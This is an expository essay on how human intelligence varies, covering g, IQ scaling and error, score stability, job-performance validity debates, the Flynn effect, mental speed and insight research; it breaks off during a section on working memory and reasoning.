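# Differences in human intelligence and whether they give a scale for artificial minds

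## How intelligence varies among people and what an IQ score measures

Psychologists use the word "intelligence" for the abilities to reason, plan, solve problems, grasp complex ideas and learn from experience. People differ in these abilities, and for more than a century psychologists have summarized the differences in a single number, now usually the intelligence quotient (IQ). Writers on artificial intelligence also assign IQs to AI systems or place them above or below "human level". Whether such statements mean anything depends on how the human scale works, and in particular on what a person's score measures.

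### Why test scores go together

The finding behind the scale, that measures of different abilities tend to correlate positively, is older than the modern IQ score. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) compared schoolchildren's rankings for intelligence with how finely they could tell apart musical pitches, lights and weights. He expressed each comparison as a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). At a village school, he compared three gradings of intelligence with tests of three senses for 24 pupils, which gave nine correlations. If intelligence and the senses were unrelated, about half of these should have been negative. All were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38. At a preparatory school, pitch discrimination correlated with the boys' standing in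 every subject, from 0.45 for mathematics to 0.66 for classics. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with the ability to tell tones apart (0.40).

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. It has appeared in many test batteries and populations, but some mental capacities don't seem to fit it. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (Han, Thompson and Reber, 2025) examined how people improve with practice without being aware of it. Volunteers pressed keys as moving cues reached a target, and the cues followed a hidden twelve-step sequence. The sequence changed each round, for up to twelve rounds. The group as a whole learned every time, but those who learned most in one round did no better than the rest in the next. Differences in working memory and processing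 speed were stable, as usual, but neither ability correlated with this kind of learning. The learning measure is a difference between two accuracy rates, which is noisy, so the study may have missed small stable differences. Still, the positive manifold was found in the tests psychologists chose for their batteries, and it need not extend to everything a mind does.

Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, so Spearman corrected for it by dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of two others, which show how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself. He tried the method on a shooting exercise in which a man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52, the man's two rounds with each other at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected figure is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or almost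 exactly 1, which fits the fact that both had aimed at the same bands. For the village school, the same calculation gives 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), again about 1. Spearman concluded that the gradings of intelligence and the tests of the senses shared the same common element, and that dissimilar mental activities are all "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He had data on only two dozen children, and corrected correlations from samples of this size are unreliable, but the method and the idea lasted.

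### Extracting the general factor

Researchers now look for the common element with factor analysis, a family of methods that replace many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions. The simplest version is principal component analysis. Suppose a thousand people take ten tests. The researcher first converts each score to a z-score, its distance from that test's average in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). The researcher then calculates the correlations between all 45 pairs of tests and arranges them in a ten-by-ten table. The next step is to give each test a weight, add up each person's weighted z-scores, and find the set of weights that spreads the thousand sums out as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the spread. The resulting weighted sum is the first principal component. A test's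 weight reflects how closely it correlates with the rest of the battery.

The variance of this sum, a measure of its spread, shows how much of the variation in the battery one dimension captures. Each z-scored test has a variance of 1, so ten tests have a total variance of 10. If every pair of K tests correlates at the same value r, the first component has a variance of 1 + (K − 1)r. With ten tests and r = 0.4, that is 4.6, or 46 per cent of the total. With no correlation, it would be 1, or 10 per cent, no more than a single test accounts for. Factor analysis in the strict sense first excludes the variance unique to each test, but the logic is similar.

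For real human test batteries, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the share at 40 to 60 per cent, a range he takes from standard works by Arthur Jensen and John Carroll. This dimension is the general factor, or g. It depends little on the choice of tests: Krakauer also reports that general factors from batteries that different teams built independently correlate above 0.95. That is good evidence that g is a robust summary of how people differ. Psychologists still dispute whether g is also a cause, a single mental capacity that makes the tests correlate. This evidence does not settle the dispute, because the arithmetic above yields a large first component whenever the correlations are positive, whatever the reason.

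### The abilities below g

If a single factor accounts for half the variance in test scores, the other half is not all noise. Spearman found evidence of this in the preparatory school he studied. What Latin translation and Latin grammar had in common correlated only 0.86 with what French prose and French dictation had in common, so each language involved something of its own beyond the common function. Over the following decades, researchers found so many such clusters of related tests that a single factor could no longer explain the correlations.

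The current model is a hierarchy, which psychologists call the Cattell-Horn-Carroll or CHC model after three of its developers. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) describes it with g at the top, 17 broad abilities below it (six of them still tentative) and narrow abilities at the base. Three of the broad abilities matter most here. Fluid intelligence, or fluid reasoning, is the deliberate solving of new problems that habits and learned procedures can't solve, such as finding the rule in a series of unfamiliar figures. Crystallised intelligence, which the model lists as comprehension knowledge, is the use of what a person has acquired from their culture, such as words, facts and ways of putting things. Working memory capacity is how much someone can hold in mind while also doing something with it, as when repeating a string of digits backwards. Commercial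 tests cover only part of the list and hardly measure hearing-based abilities, for example. Virtually all the subtests in the major batteries fall under g and six broad abilities, which are these three plus processing speed, visual processing and the efficiency with which people learn and store new information.

Two people can get the same overall IQ score with different strengths, one with a large vocabulary and the other with quick reasoning about shapes. By design, the overall score does not show this difference.

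### From raw score to IQ

A test result starts as a raw score, say 44 right answers out of 60. On its own this means little, since the test maker could have written easier or harder questions. So before publication the maker gives the test to a norm sample, typically a couple of thousand people who together resemble the population, and sorts their results by age. A new taker's 44 gets its meaning from the share of people of the same age in that sample who did worse. If 84 per cent did, the scorer finds the point on the normal curve (the symmetrical bell curve) that has 84 per cent of the area to its left. That point lies one standard deviation above the middle, so z = 1. The last step is a convention:

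IQ = 100 + 15 × z

and the result is 115. Where a battery has many subtests, each of them goes through a conversion of this kind, and the sum of the converted scores goes through one more. The rest of the scale follows from the curve.

| IQ | Standard deviations from the mean | Percentile | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −2 | 2nd | 98 in 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 50th | 1 in 2 |
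| 115 | +1 | 84th | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | +2 | 98th | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | +3 | 99.9th | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | +4 | 99.997th | 1 in 32,000 |

Every test has some measurement error, which psychometricians express through reliability, roughly the correlation between two equivalent versions of a test that the same people take close together. With a reliability of 0.95, which is very good, the standard error of a single score is 15 × √(1 − 0.95), or 3.4 points. The 95 per cent band extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.6 points, on either side of the score. A measured 115 is therefore compatible with anything from 108 to 122, or roughly the 71st percentile to the 92nd. Because the errors combine when comparing two people, their scores must be more than nine points apart to show with the same confidence that they differ.

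An IQ of 115 thus indicates a person's rank relative to other people. The scale has no true zero, so ratios between scores are meaningless, and a score of 140 does not represent twice the intelligence of a score of 70. The mean of 100 and the standard deviation of 15 are arbitrary. If the scale had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of more than two and a half.

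The IQ scale also has no fixed unit like the centimetre. The 15 points between 100 and 115 and the 15 points between 130 and 145 are equal steps along a normal curve, but scorers impose that curve by ranking people's results and spreading the ranks over it. They could do the same with house prices or the heights of a basketball team. The scores therefore cannot show whether someone at 145 exceeds someone at 130 by as much ability as someone at 115 exceeds someone at 100.

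IQ scores are less well grounded towards the top of the scale because so few people in a norm sample score that high. A sample of 2,000 contains on average fewer than three people above 145, and it would take about sixteen such samples to expect one person above 160. Scores in that range come from extending the curve beyond the people used to define it, and they depend on a handful of the hardest test items. The curve implies that about one person in eight billion, roughly the population of the Earth, would score above 195. The formula can produce a score of 250, but that score does not correspond to any rank among human beings.

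### How long a score lasts

If a score is a rank, its stability depends on whether people keep their places when they are tested again. Breit and colleagues pooled 205 studies that had tested a total of 87,408 people more than once. Across the various abilities, the scores of people tested at age 20 and again five years later correlated at 0.76. Stability was low in preschool children, rose steeply through childhood and stayed high from late adolescence into old age. Rankings in general intelligence were the most stable, with adult correlations levelling off around 0.84, while those in fluid reasoning and working memory capacity were somewhat less stable. Breit and colleagues call for a correlation of at least 0.80 when a score is used to make a decision about an individual, and the scores of children under seven do not reach it even over short intervals.

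The longest records come from Scotland, where the Scottish Mental Surveys tested schoolchildren at age 11 and researchers traced and retested some of them in old age. Breit and colleagues cite correlations between the two scores of 0.67 after 59 years and 0.54 after 79 years. *Developmental changes in high cognitive ability children* gives 0.73 to 0.78 for the same surveys. The higher figures probably include a correction, because survivors who return for a test at 70 or 80 vary less in ability than the original children did.

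These correlations are high for psychology, but people's scores can still change considerably. *Intelligence as a Developing Function* points out that a correlation of 0.7 between two occasions leaves over half of the variation unexplained (0.7 squared is 0.49). *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent (about 131 or above), admits its members for life. With a correlation of 0.67, children who score 131 at age 11 should score about 121 on average at age 70, which is in the top 8 per cent, and many will score at least ten points above or below that.

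A person's IQ can stay the same while their abilities change, because the score compares them with people their own age. Fluid reasoning, processing speed and working memory begin to decline after young adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing until late in life. The average IQ of 70-year-olds is still 100, because the test norms set it at 100 for each age group.

### What scores predict

*Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, finds consistent relationships between ability tests and both academic and job performance. Childhood scores are also associated with later health, including the risks of dementia and early death. *Instability in longitudinal childhood IQ scores of Guatemalan high SES individuals* points out that all nine studies in a systematic review of IQ and mortality relied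 on a single childhood test, although individual children's scores fluctuate a good deal. Random fluctuation would normally weaken a link, so the true association may well be stronger than the measured one.

Psychologists disagree most about how strongly IQ is linked to job performance. For two decades the standard figure was a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31. Someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the mean, would be expected to perform at about the 85th percentile of workers on the old figure and about the 73rd on the new one.

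The revision concerns a correction for range restriction. If a firm hires only the top tenth of applicants on an ability test, its employees' scores hardly vary, so they correlate weakly with performance, even though the test would have sorted the whole pool of applicants well. Researchers therefore scale the correlation up, by an amount that depends on how much narrower the spread of scores is among employees than among applicants. Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but argue, in a 2023 follow-up for practitioners, that earlier reviewers applied it too widely. Those reviewers took their correction factors from studies that tested applicants and followed them up, where restriction can be severe, and applied them to every study. About 80 per cent of the studies had instead tested people already in the job, whose employers had almost never picked them by the test in question, so the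 large correction inflated the result. The follow-up also reports that 113 pooled studies from the twenty-first century give a corrected correlation of only 0.23. The older data came largely from manufacturing, and the proposed explanation is that teamwork and similar behaviour now make up more of what employers count as performance.

Ones and Viswesvaran soon replied in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* that correcting studies of current employees is appropriate. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that whether or not employers use a test, they select on ability through school certificates and interviews, and that people tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. He adds that the 0.51 applied to jobs of medium complexity, whereas the new figure combines all jobs. Sackett's group answered a similar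 critique in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), saying that strong restriction among current employees is possible but uncommon. They calculate that it requires both a hiring method that correlates above 0.70 with the test and an employer who hires at most one in ten applicants.

Both sides can be right, since they are partly answering different questions. An employer wants to know how well a test sorts the people who apply, and much of the drifting has already happened by then. An estimate of how much ability matters across the whole human range needs to include the drifting too, so 0.31 is probably too low for that purpose.

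The choice of performance measure matters at least as much as the correction. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, another of the replies, cites Project A, a large US Army research programme in which general mental ability correlated 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers and 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. Sackett and colleagues themselves expect ability to predict what people can do at full effort better than how they work from day to day. They still regard it as the best available predictor of success in long and expensive training, though nobody had yet rechecked the training figures for the same overcorrection. *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing* (Woods and Patterson, 2024) proposes giving the tests less weight in graduate selection now and eventually dropping them there, while *In defence of cognitive ability testing*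 (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for their continued use.

### Norms that move

An IQ score ranks a person against a norm sample, so it depends on when that sample was tested. In the 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, noticed that people who took an old and a new edition of the same test scored higher on the old one, because its norm sample had performed less well. He then found, across countries, that performance had risen by about three IQ points a decade through much of the twentieth century, a rise now called the Flynn effect. Ordinary scores don't show this rise because each new norm sample resets the average to 100. At three points a decade, a performance that scored 100 against the norms of 1950 would score about 85 against those of 2000.

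Few researchers believe that the average person in 1950 was as limited as a score of 85 suggests today. Scores rose more on abstract puzzles than on vocabulary or arithmetic, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rise in one general ability. Longer schooling is one proposed explanation for the rise. In Norway, Denmark and Finland, which test most of their young men for military service, scores later stopped rising and then fell. In Norway, the fall began with men born around the mid-1970s. An IQ score is therefore relative to a particular population at a particular time, even when neither is stated.

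Psychologists can thus rank people reliably, and adults' ranks are fairly stable over time, but the ranking doesn't measure an amount of anything. It also doesn't explain why one person ranks above another, which could be because of faster thinking, a larger memory, better schooling or something in the brain. Whether a machine can be placed on a scale that only ranks people against each other also remains open.

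## Why some people think faster and reach insights sooner

According to *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, the American psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed that the speed of elementary mental operations, such as taking in a stimulus or retrieving something from memory, contributes to the general factor in intelligence tests. A hard problem takes many such operations, and what a person holds in mind fades within seconds, so someone who completes each step slightly sooner can complete more steps before forgetting earlier results. Since every mental test needs these operations, a single difference in speed would affect scores on all of them and produce the positive manifold.

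### Three ways to measure mental speed

The oldest measure is reaction time. Der and Deary (2017), in *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, tested 2,196 adults aged about 30, 50 or 69, a sample broadly representative of the west of Scotland. In the simple task, people pressed a button whenever a zero appeared on a small screen. In the four-choice task, they rested four fingers on four buttons and pressed the one that matched the digit shown. The 30-year-olds averaged 290 milliseconds on the simple task and 539 on the four-choice task. People who scored higher on a general intelligence test tended to react faster, so the correlations between score and reaction time are negative. From the youngest group to the oldest, they were −0.27, −0.30 and −0.32 for the simple task and −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53 for the four-choice task.

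Simple reaction time is also the noisier measure. Its scores correlate at 0.67 across repeated sessions, compared with 0.92 for choice reaction time. Among the 50-year-olds, Spearman's correction for measurement error strengthens the correlations with intelligence test scores to about −0.38 for simple reaction time and −0.51 for choice reaction time. Noise therefore explains some of the gap, but having to choose also seems to bring the task closer to what intelligence tests measure.

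Many earlier studies found weaker links between reaction time and intelligence. The Psychologist gives a mean uncorrected correlation of −0.22, or 5 per cent of the variance, against −0.49, or 24 per cent, for four-choice reactions in a representative Scottish sample of 55-year-olds. The lower figure comes partly from samples whose members differ little in ability, which weakens correlations. The Scottish figures may overstate the link. The intelligence test had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, or about nine seconds a question, so people who responded quickly could gain points through speed alone.

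Inspection time tasks don't require a fast response. *Brain Peak Width of Skeletonized Mean Diffusivity (PSMD) and Cognitive Function* describes a version in which two vertical lines appear for between 6 and 200 milliseconds before a pattern covers them, so that the viewer can take in nothing more. The viewer then says which line was longer, with no time limit, and is scored only on accuracy over 150 trials. Ritchie, Tucker-Drob and Deary (2014), in *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing*, followed 628 people from age 70 to 76 and found a correlation of 0.46 between performance on this task and intelligence. Across studies with more than 4,100 participants, the average correlation has a magnitude of about 0.30 before statistical corrections and 0.51 after them. It is striking that skill at comparing the lengths of two lines is related at all to vocabulary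 or reasoning, and this is probably the best single argument for Jensen's theory.

The third measure comes from electrodes on the scalp, which record a series of voltage peaks after each stimulus. Early peaks, at about a tenth of a second, reflect perception, and later ones, such as the P3 at about three tenths, reflect evaluating the stimulus and updating memory. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017), in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, recorded these peaks in 122 people aged 18 to 60 during three tasks, in two sessions about eight months apart. One was a reaction-time task like the Scottish one. In another, participants saw up to five digits and then judged whether a further digit had been among them. In the third, they judged whether two letters were the same. The researchers used a statistical model to separate each person's stable speed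 from the noise of single tasks and sessions.

The late peaks came earlier in people with higher general intelligence, with a correlation of −0.89, or about 80 per cent of the variance. Speed in pressing the keys correlated with intelligence at only 0.43. The early peaks came slightly later in more intelligent people (0.33), whereas every stage should have been faster if intelligence depended on faster nerve conduction throughout the brain.

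A correlation as strong as 0.89 is rare in psychology, and the same laboratory later checked it. In *How robust is the relationship between neural processing speed and cognitive abilities?*, Schubert, Löffler and colleagues (2023) tested 148 new participants and analysed the recordings in many defensible ways, varying the filters and the definition of a peak. The correlations ranged from −0.49 to −0.78, or from 24 to 61 per cent of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the earlier figure was probably an overestimate. The link remained, but its size depended heavily on analytic choices unrelated to intelligence. For ordinary reaction times, Schubert and colleagues put the shared variance at up to 10 per cent for single tasks and 20 to 50 per cent for broad batteries of tasks.

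These measures don't all capture the same kind of speed. Nettelbeck (2001), in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities*, reviewed 25 years of work and no longer accepted that inspection time measures the speed of a single mechanism. In *Two Speed Factors of Visual Recognition Independently Correlated with Fluid Intelligence*, inspection time and the speed of mentally rotating a shape each correlated with a reasoning test but not significantly with each other. Bundil, Baltruschat and Zhang (2024), in *Characterising and differentiating cognitive and motor speed in older adults*, studied 2,124 Britons born in 1946. Intelligence, measured in childhood and at age 26, predicted their reaction times in their early sixties. It did not predict how fast they searched a page for the letters p and w once the analysis allowed for social class, memory and health.

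### How evidence turns into a decision

Two people can have the same reaction time for different reasons, because a reaction time is the sum of several parts. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, separates those parts. In the model, someone deciding between two answers collects evidence moment by moment, and each piece moves a running total towards one answer or the other. The total starts halfway between two boundaries, and when it reaches one, the person gives the corresponding answer.

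Four quantities govern the process. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer. Noise, s, makes it wander, so that it sometimes hits the wrong boundary. The boundary separation, a, reflects caution, because a wider gap demands more evidence. Non-decision time covers seeing the stimulus and moving the finger. For a person with no initial bias, the model gives

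accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−va/s²))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × (1 − e^(−va/s²)) / (1 + e^(−va/s²))

Suppose two people both have noise of 0.1 and a boundary separation of 0.1, but one has a drift rate of 0.2 and the other 0.3. For the first person, va/s² is 0.2 × 0.1 / 0.01, or 2. Accuracy is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), which is 88 per cent, and the mean decision time is 0.25 × 0.76, or 0.19 seconds. For the second, va/s² is 3, which gives an accuracy of 95 per cent and a mean decision time of 0.15 seconds. A higher drift rate makes a person both faster and more accurate, while a wider boundary makes a person more accurate but slower, as the lower half of the table shows.

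| Drift rate | Boundary separation | Right answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 88% | 190 ms |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 95% | 151 ms |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 95% | 339 ms |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 99% | 245 ms |

The example also suggests why raw reaction times correlate only modestly with intelligence. If seeing and pressing take another 300 milliseconds, the first two people respond in 490 and 451 milliseconds. One takes in evidence 50 per cent faster, but their reaction times differ by only 8 per cent, which differences in caution or finger speed can easily hide.

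When researchers fit the model to real responses, the advantage of more intelligent people lies in the drift rate. Schubert and colleagues report that many studies consistently find this advantage, but no comparable one in encoding the stimulus or in moving. The pattern for ageing is different. In *Disentangling the Effects of Processing Speed*, older participants accumulated evidence no more slowly than younger ones, and non-decision time accounted for part of the link between age and lower fluid intelligence. Two people can therefore be slow for unrelated reasons, and only slow evidence accumulation has much to do with differences in intelligence among people of the same age.

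What looks like fast processing may partly be a clearer signal, because the drift rate depends on noise as well as speed. The model has no natural unit of evidence, so researchers fix the noise at a conventional value and express everything else relative to it. Someone with cleaner evidence therefore gets a higher drift rate, even if nothing in their brain runs faster. More intelligent people do tend to be more precise, even when time is not short. Mikellidou, Lambrou and colleagues (2023), in *Visual orientation discrimination skills*, showed 92 young adults pairs of tilted stripes for half a second each and asked which was turned further clockwise. People with higher IQs could tell smaller differences apart (a correlation of −0.39 between IQ and the smallest difference they noticed). That is about as strong as many correlations with reaction time, and close to what Spearman found with pitch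 and weights in 1904.

### Slower on hard problems

*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) reports that people with higher general intelligence did better on tests of simple processing speed but took longer to solve hard problems. This suggests that they don't simply have faster brains. The data came from 1,176 young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large American brain-imaging study. General intelligence correlated 0.25 and 0.43 with scores on two tests of simple processing speed. Participants also took an untimed 24-item matrix test, in which each item shows a pattern with a piece missing and the taker works out the rule that supplies it. The time a person needed for a correct answer on this test correlated 0.50 with general intelligence and 0.72 with the number of items solved.

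The test's design alone could have produced this result. Its items get harder, and it stops after five wrong answers in a row, so high scorers see more of the harder items, which take longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people item by item. People with higher scores reached the right answer faster on the first eight items but took longer on the other sixteen. However, the test is multiple-choice, so low scorers' correct answers on the hardest items include many lucky guesses, which take little time. High scorers may appear slower on those items partly because their real solutions are being compared with guesses.

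The diffusion model can accommodate both halves of the finding. In the table, someone with the higher drift rate and the wider boundary takes 245 milliseconds, compared with 190 for someone with neither, but makes far fewer mistakes. However, a matrix problem involves more than one long decision, because the solver has to split it into parts, try a rule for each and remember the partial results until they fit together. Someone who settles on the first plausible rule will finish early and often be wrong.

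Schirner and colleagues looked for a mechanism by building a computer model of each of 650 participants' brains from their scans. When activity in the model's regions was more synchronized, its decision circuit gathered evidence for longer before deciding and made fewer errors. The link was weak in the participants. The average correlation of activity between their brain regions had a correlation of 0.13 with solving time and only 0.02 with general intelligence. The simulation shows one way a brain could trade speed for accuracy, but it is weak evidence that this is why people differ.

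### Attempts to raise mental speed

Deary and Ritchie regard the link between speed and intelligence as well established, but they repeat the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh's warning against inferring a cause from a correlation. Speed may raise intelligence, or good attention or a healthy brain could improve both. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities by making people faster and testing whether they also reason better.

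Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, used nicotine patches to test whether speeding people up raises their intelligence scores. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which patches contained nicotine and which were placebos. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference abstract of the experiment, gives the figures for 47 people, each tested under both conditions. Nicotine shortened reaction times in the digit-memory task (p = 0.026) and made the P3 brain response occur earlier (p = 0.010). Intelligence scores did not change significantly (p = 0.078). *Faster, but not smarter* concludes that speed does not cause intelligence and that a structural property of the brain probably affects both.

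The figures don't support quite so firm a conclusion. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 8 per cent of the variance in reaction times and 5 per cent in intelligence scores, and with 47 people an effect on the scores could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The patches also changed speed for only a few hours, which is too short to show an effect if speed matters mainly because quick children learn more over many years. An older experiment, *Smoking and Raven IQ*, found that people scored higher on a matrix test in sessions when they smoked than when they didn't. But people know whether they have smoked, and regular smokers concentrate badly when deprived of cigarettes, so the placebo experiment deserves more weight.

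Practice has similar results. People who train on speed tasks get faster at them, but Schirner and colleagues note that the gain does not carry over to measures they have not practised, and they count this as evidence against speed as the cause of intelligence. The experiments do not rule out a small or slow effect of speed, but they do not support the idea that speeding up elementary operations makes an adult noticeably better at solving problems.

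### What counts as an insight

People can usually solve matrix problems by working through them steadily. With other problems, they make no progress for a while and then suddenly see the answer, which psychologists call insight. It often comes after the solver sees the problem in a new way, and usually with a feeling of certainty (the "aha" experience).

One common measure is the remote associates test, which the American psychologist Sarnoff Mednick published in 1962. Each item gives three words, such as *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake*, and the test taker looks for a fourth that goes with all of them, which in this case is *cheese*. The first associations usually fit only one or two of the words. Because the items are short and have a single answer, researchers can present dozens in a session and ask after each whether the solution came suddenly or step by step.

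In restructuring problems, by contrast, the obvious reading of the problem rules out the solution. In matchstick arithmetic, people correct a false equation in Roman numerals by moving one stick. Most solve VI = VII + I by moving a stick from one numeral to another, giving VII = VI + I. Far fewer solve III = III + III, which requires turning the upright stick of the plus sign to make III = III = III. People rarely consider this because they assume that only the numerals can change and that an equation has one equals sign. In the nine-dot problem, people have to connect a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen, which is possible only if the lines extend beyond the square.

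Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe showed in 1987 that people experience insight problems differently from routine ones. Their participants rated how close they felt to a solution every 15 seconds. The ratings rose steadily during algebra problems but stayed low during insight problems until shortly before the answer came.

### A special process or ordinary thinking

Some researchers take this suddenness as a sign of a separate mental process. In the 1990s, Stellan Ohlsson and Günther Knoblich proposed that people get stuck because prior knowledge leads them to represent the problem wrongly, and that more effort doesn't help while they keep that representation. In their account, people can reach the solution once they drop an unnecessary assumption or break up a familiar unit such as the plus sign, which happens largely outside deliberate control.

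Brain recordings give this view some support. Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues, in *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight* (2004), found a burst of high-frequency activity over the right temporal lobe about 0.3 seconds before people announced a sudden solution, but not before step-by-step ones. Becker, Sommer and Cabeza, in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* (2025), scanned people as they tried to recognize objects in stark black-and-white images. When people felt a strong sense of insight, activity patterns in their visual areas changed more, and they remembered the solution better days later. At least for pictures, then, seeing a problem in a new way involves a measurable change in how the brain represents it.

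Sudden solutions also appear to demand less attention. In *Aha! under pressure*, Stuyck, Cleeremans and Van den Bussche (2022) had 105 students solve remote-associates word puzzles while some of the students also kept digits in mind. The extra load reduced the number of puzzles they solved step by step but not the number they solved with an aha.

Researchers who regard insight as ordinary thinking reply that a gradual process can end in a sudden experience. In 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba tested the nine-dot problem by telling people that they had to draw outside the square. If the assumption that lines must stay inside the square were the only obstacle, this hint should have let people solve the problem, but only about a quarter or fewer did. The rest still had to search and plan to find the right four lines among very many possibilities. On this view, people try what looks promising,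 notice that it fails and move on to less obvious options, and the answer feels sudden because only the last step succeeds.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one mainly concerns the last moments before a solution and the other concerns how people reach that point. Neither establishes why some people find solutions more often than others.

### Who reaches insights

*Much ado about aha!* (Chuderski and Jastrzębski, 2018) examined that question in an unusually large study. Its 318 adult participants attempted 40 insight problems, including matchstick, spatial and remote-associates items, and took four tests of fluid reasoning and thirteen of working memory. Success on the insight problems had a correlation of about 0.92 with fluid reasoning after correction for measurement error, which amounts to 84.6 per cent shared variance. The correlation with working memory capacity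 was about 0.72, or 51.8 per cent shared variance. Both correlations were as strong for problems that people solved with an aha experience as for those they solved without one.

The correlation of 0.92 is strong evidence against a separate talent for insight, at least of the kind that laboratory puzzles measure. If sudden solutions depended on a separate ability, enough people would be good at insight problems and mediocre at matrices to bring the correlation well below that. The aha experience itself may still be distinctive.

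A few results suggest that mental control can hinder insight. DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth (2016) reported in *When higher working memory capacity hinders insight* that people with more working memory capacity did worse on a matchstick problem that required them to drop an assumption. Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues (2005) gave matchstick problems to patients with damage to the outer part of the frontal lobes, which helps to keep thinking on course. On the hardest kind, 82 per cent of the patients succeeded, against 43 per cent of healthy people. People with weaker control may be less likely to assume that the usual rules of arithmetic apply. In Chuderski and Jastrzębski's broader battery, however, people with more working memory capacity tended to solve more problems at every level of ability, so the exceptions are probably limited to a narrow kind of problem.

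Knowledge can help or hinder too. Nobody can answer *cheese* without knowing the phrase *cottage cheese*, but knowledge also determines which ideas come to mind first. Jennifer Wiley's *Expertise as Mental Set* (1998) used items such as *plate*, *broken* and *shot*, whose answer is *glass*. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on them than people who knew little, because *plate* made them think of *home plate*.

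In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) measured the same effect in chess by giving strong players positions with a familiar winning method and a shorter, less familiar one. When the familiar method was available, the experts found the shorter one only about as well as players three standard deviations weaker. The effect was smaller in stronger players, whose extensive knowledge gave them alternatives as well as the ready answer that moderate knowledge supplies.

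### How much of this is speed

These studies mostly count how many problems people solve within a time limit, so "sooner" means before time runs out. Multiplying two of the correlations gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in insight is due to speed. In Schubert and colleagues' 2017 experiment, reaction speed correlated 0.43 with general intelligence. If speed affects insight only through reasoning, and reasoning correlates 0.92 with insight, then speed and insight should correlate at about 0.43 × 0.92, or 0.40. Speed would then account for about 16 per cent of the variance in insight. The calculation combines different samples and treats general intelligence and fluid reasoning as the same thing, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

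The late brain responses would give a larger share, from about 20 to just over 50 per cent using the 2023 replication's correlations. But those responses reflect evaluating a stimulus and updating memory, which are already part of thinking, so their timing is a poor measure of raw speed. The share that raw speed causes is probably below a sixth, because some of the correlation must come from attention, clear perception and general brain health, and speeding people up has not reliably improved their reasoning.

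People who reach ideas sooner therefore seem to do so mostly because of how they search and how they represent the problem. Those who do well try more possibilities without losing track of them, reject a plausible wrong answer instead of settling for it, and question the assumption that blocks the solution. The studies can't precisely separate the effects of search and representation, because the same people tend to be good at both. The effect of knowledge is even harder to measure, because puzzle researchers choose problems that need little of it. Their results therefore understate its importance in fields such as chess or medicine, where people may not think of the right idea at all without it.

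## Why some people hold and remember more

People use working memory to keep partial results in mind for a few seconds, as when solving a matrix problem. A chess player who recognizes a position or a doctor who recognizes a rare illness is using long-term memory to draw on things learned years earlier. The two kinds of memory depend on each other, but people differ in them for largely different reasons, and someone with an extraordinary long-term memory may have an ordinary working memory.

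### Working memory and reasoning

Researchers usually measure working memory capacity with complex span tasks, in which people memorize items while doing something else. In one version, an equation with an answer appears on a screen for six seconds. The person judges whether the answer is correct and memorizes it even if it is wrong. After three to seven equations, they repeat the answers in order. The arithmetic is easy, but doing it makes it hard to rehearse the list silently.

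Scores on working memory tasks correlate strongly with reasoning ability. In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990), Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal tested four groups, of 723, 412, 415 and 594 people. In one kind of task they used, described in Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, people saw letters such as H, N, C, received an instruction such as "add 4", and had to answer L, R, G. Kyllonen and Christal then correlated what the working memory tasks had in common with what the reasoning tests had in common, a method that removes most measurement error. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.90, which means that working memory and reasoning shared 64 to 81 per cent of their variance.

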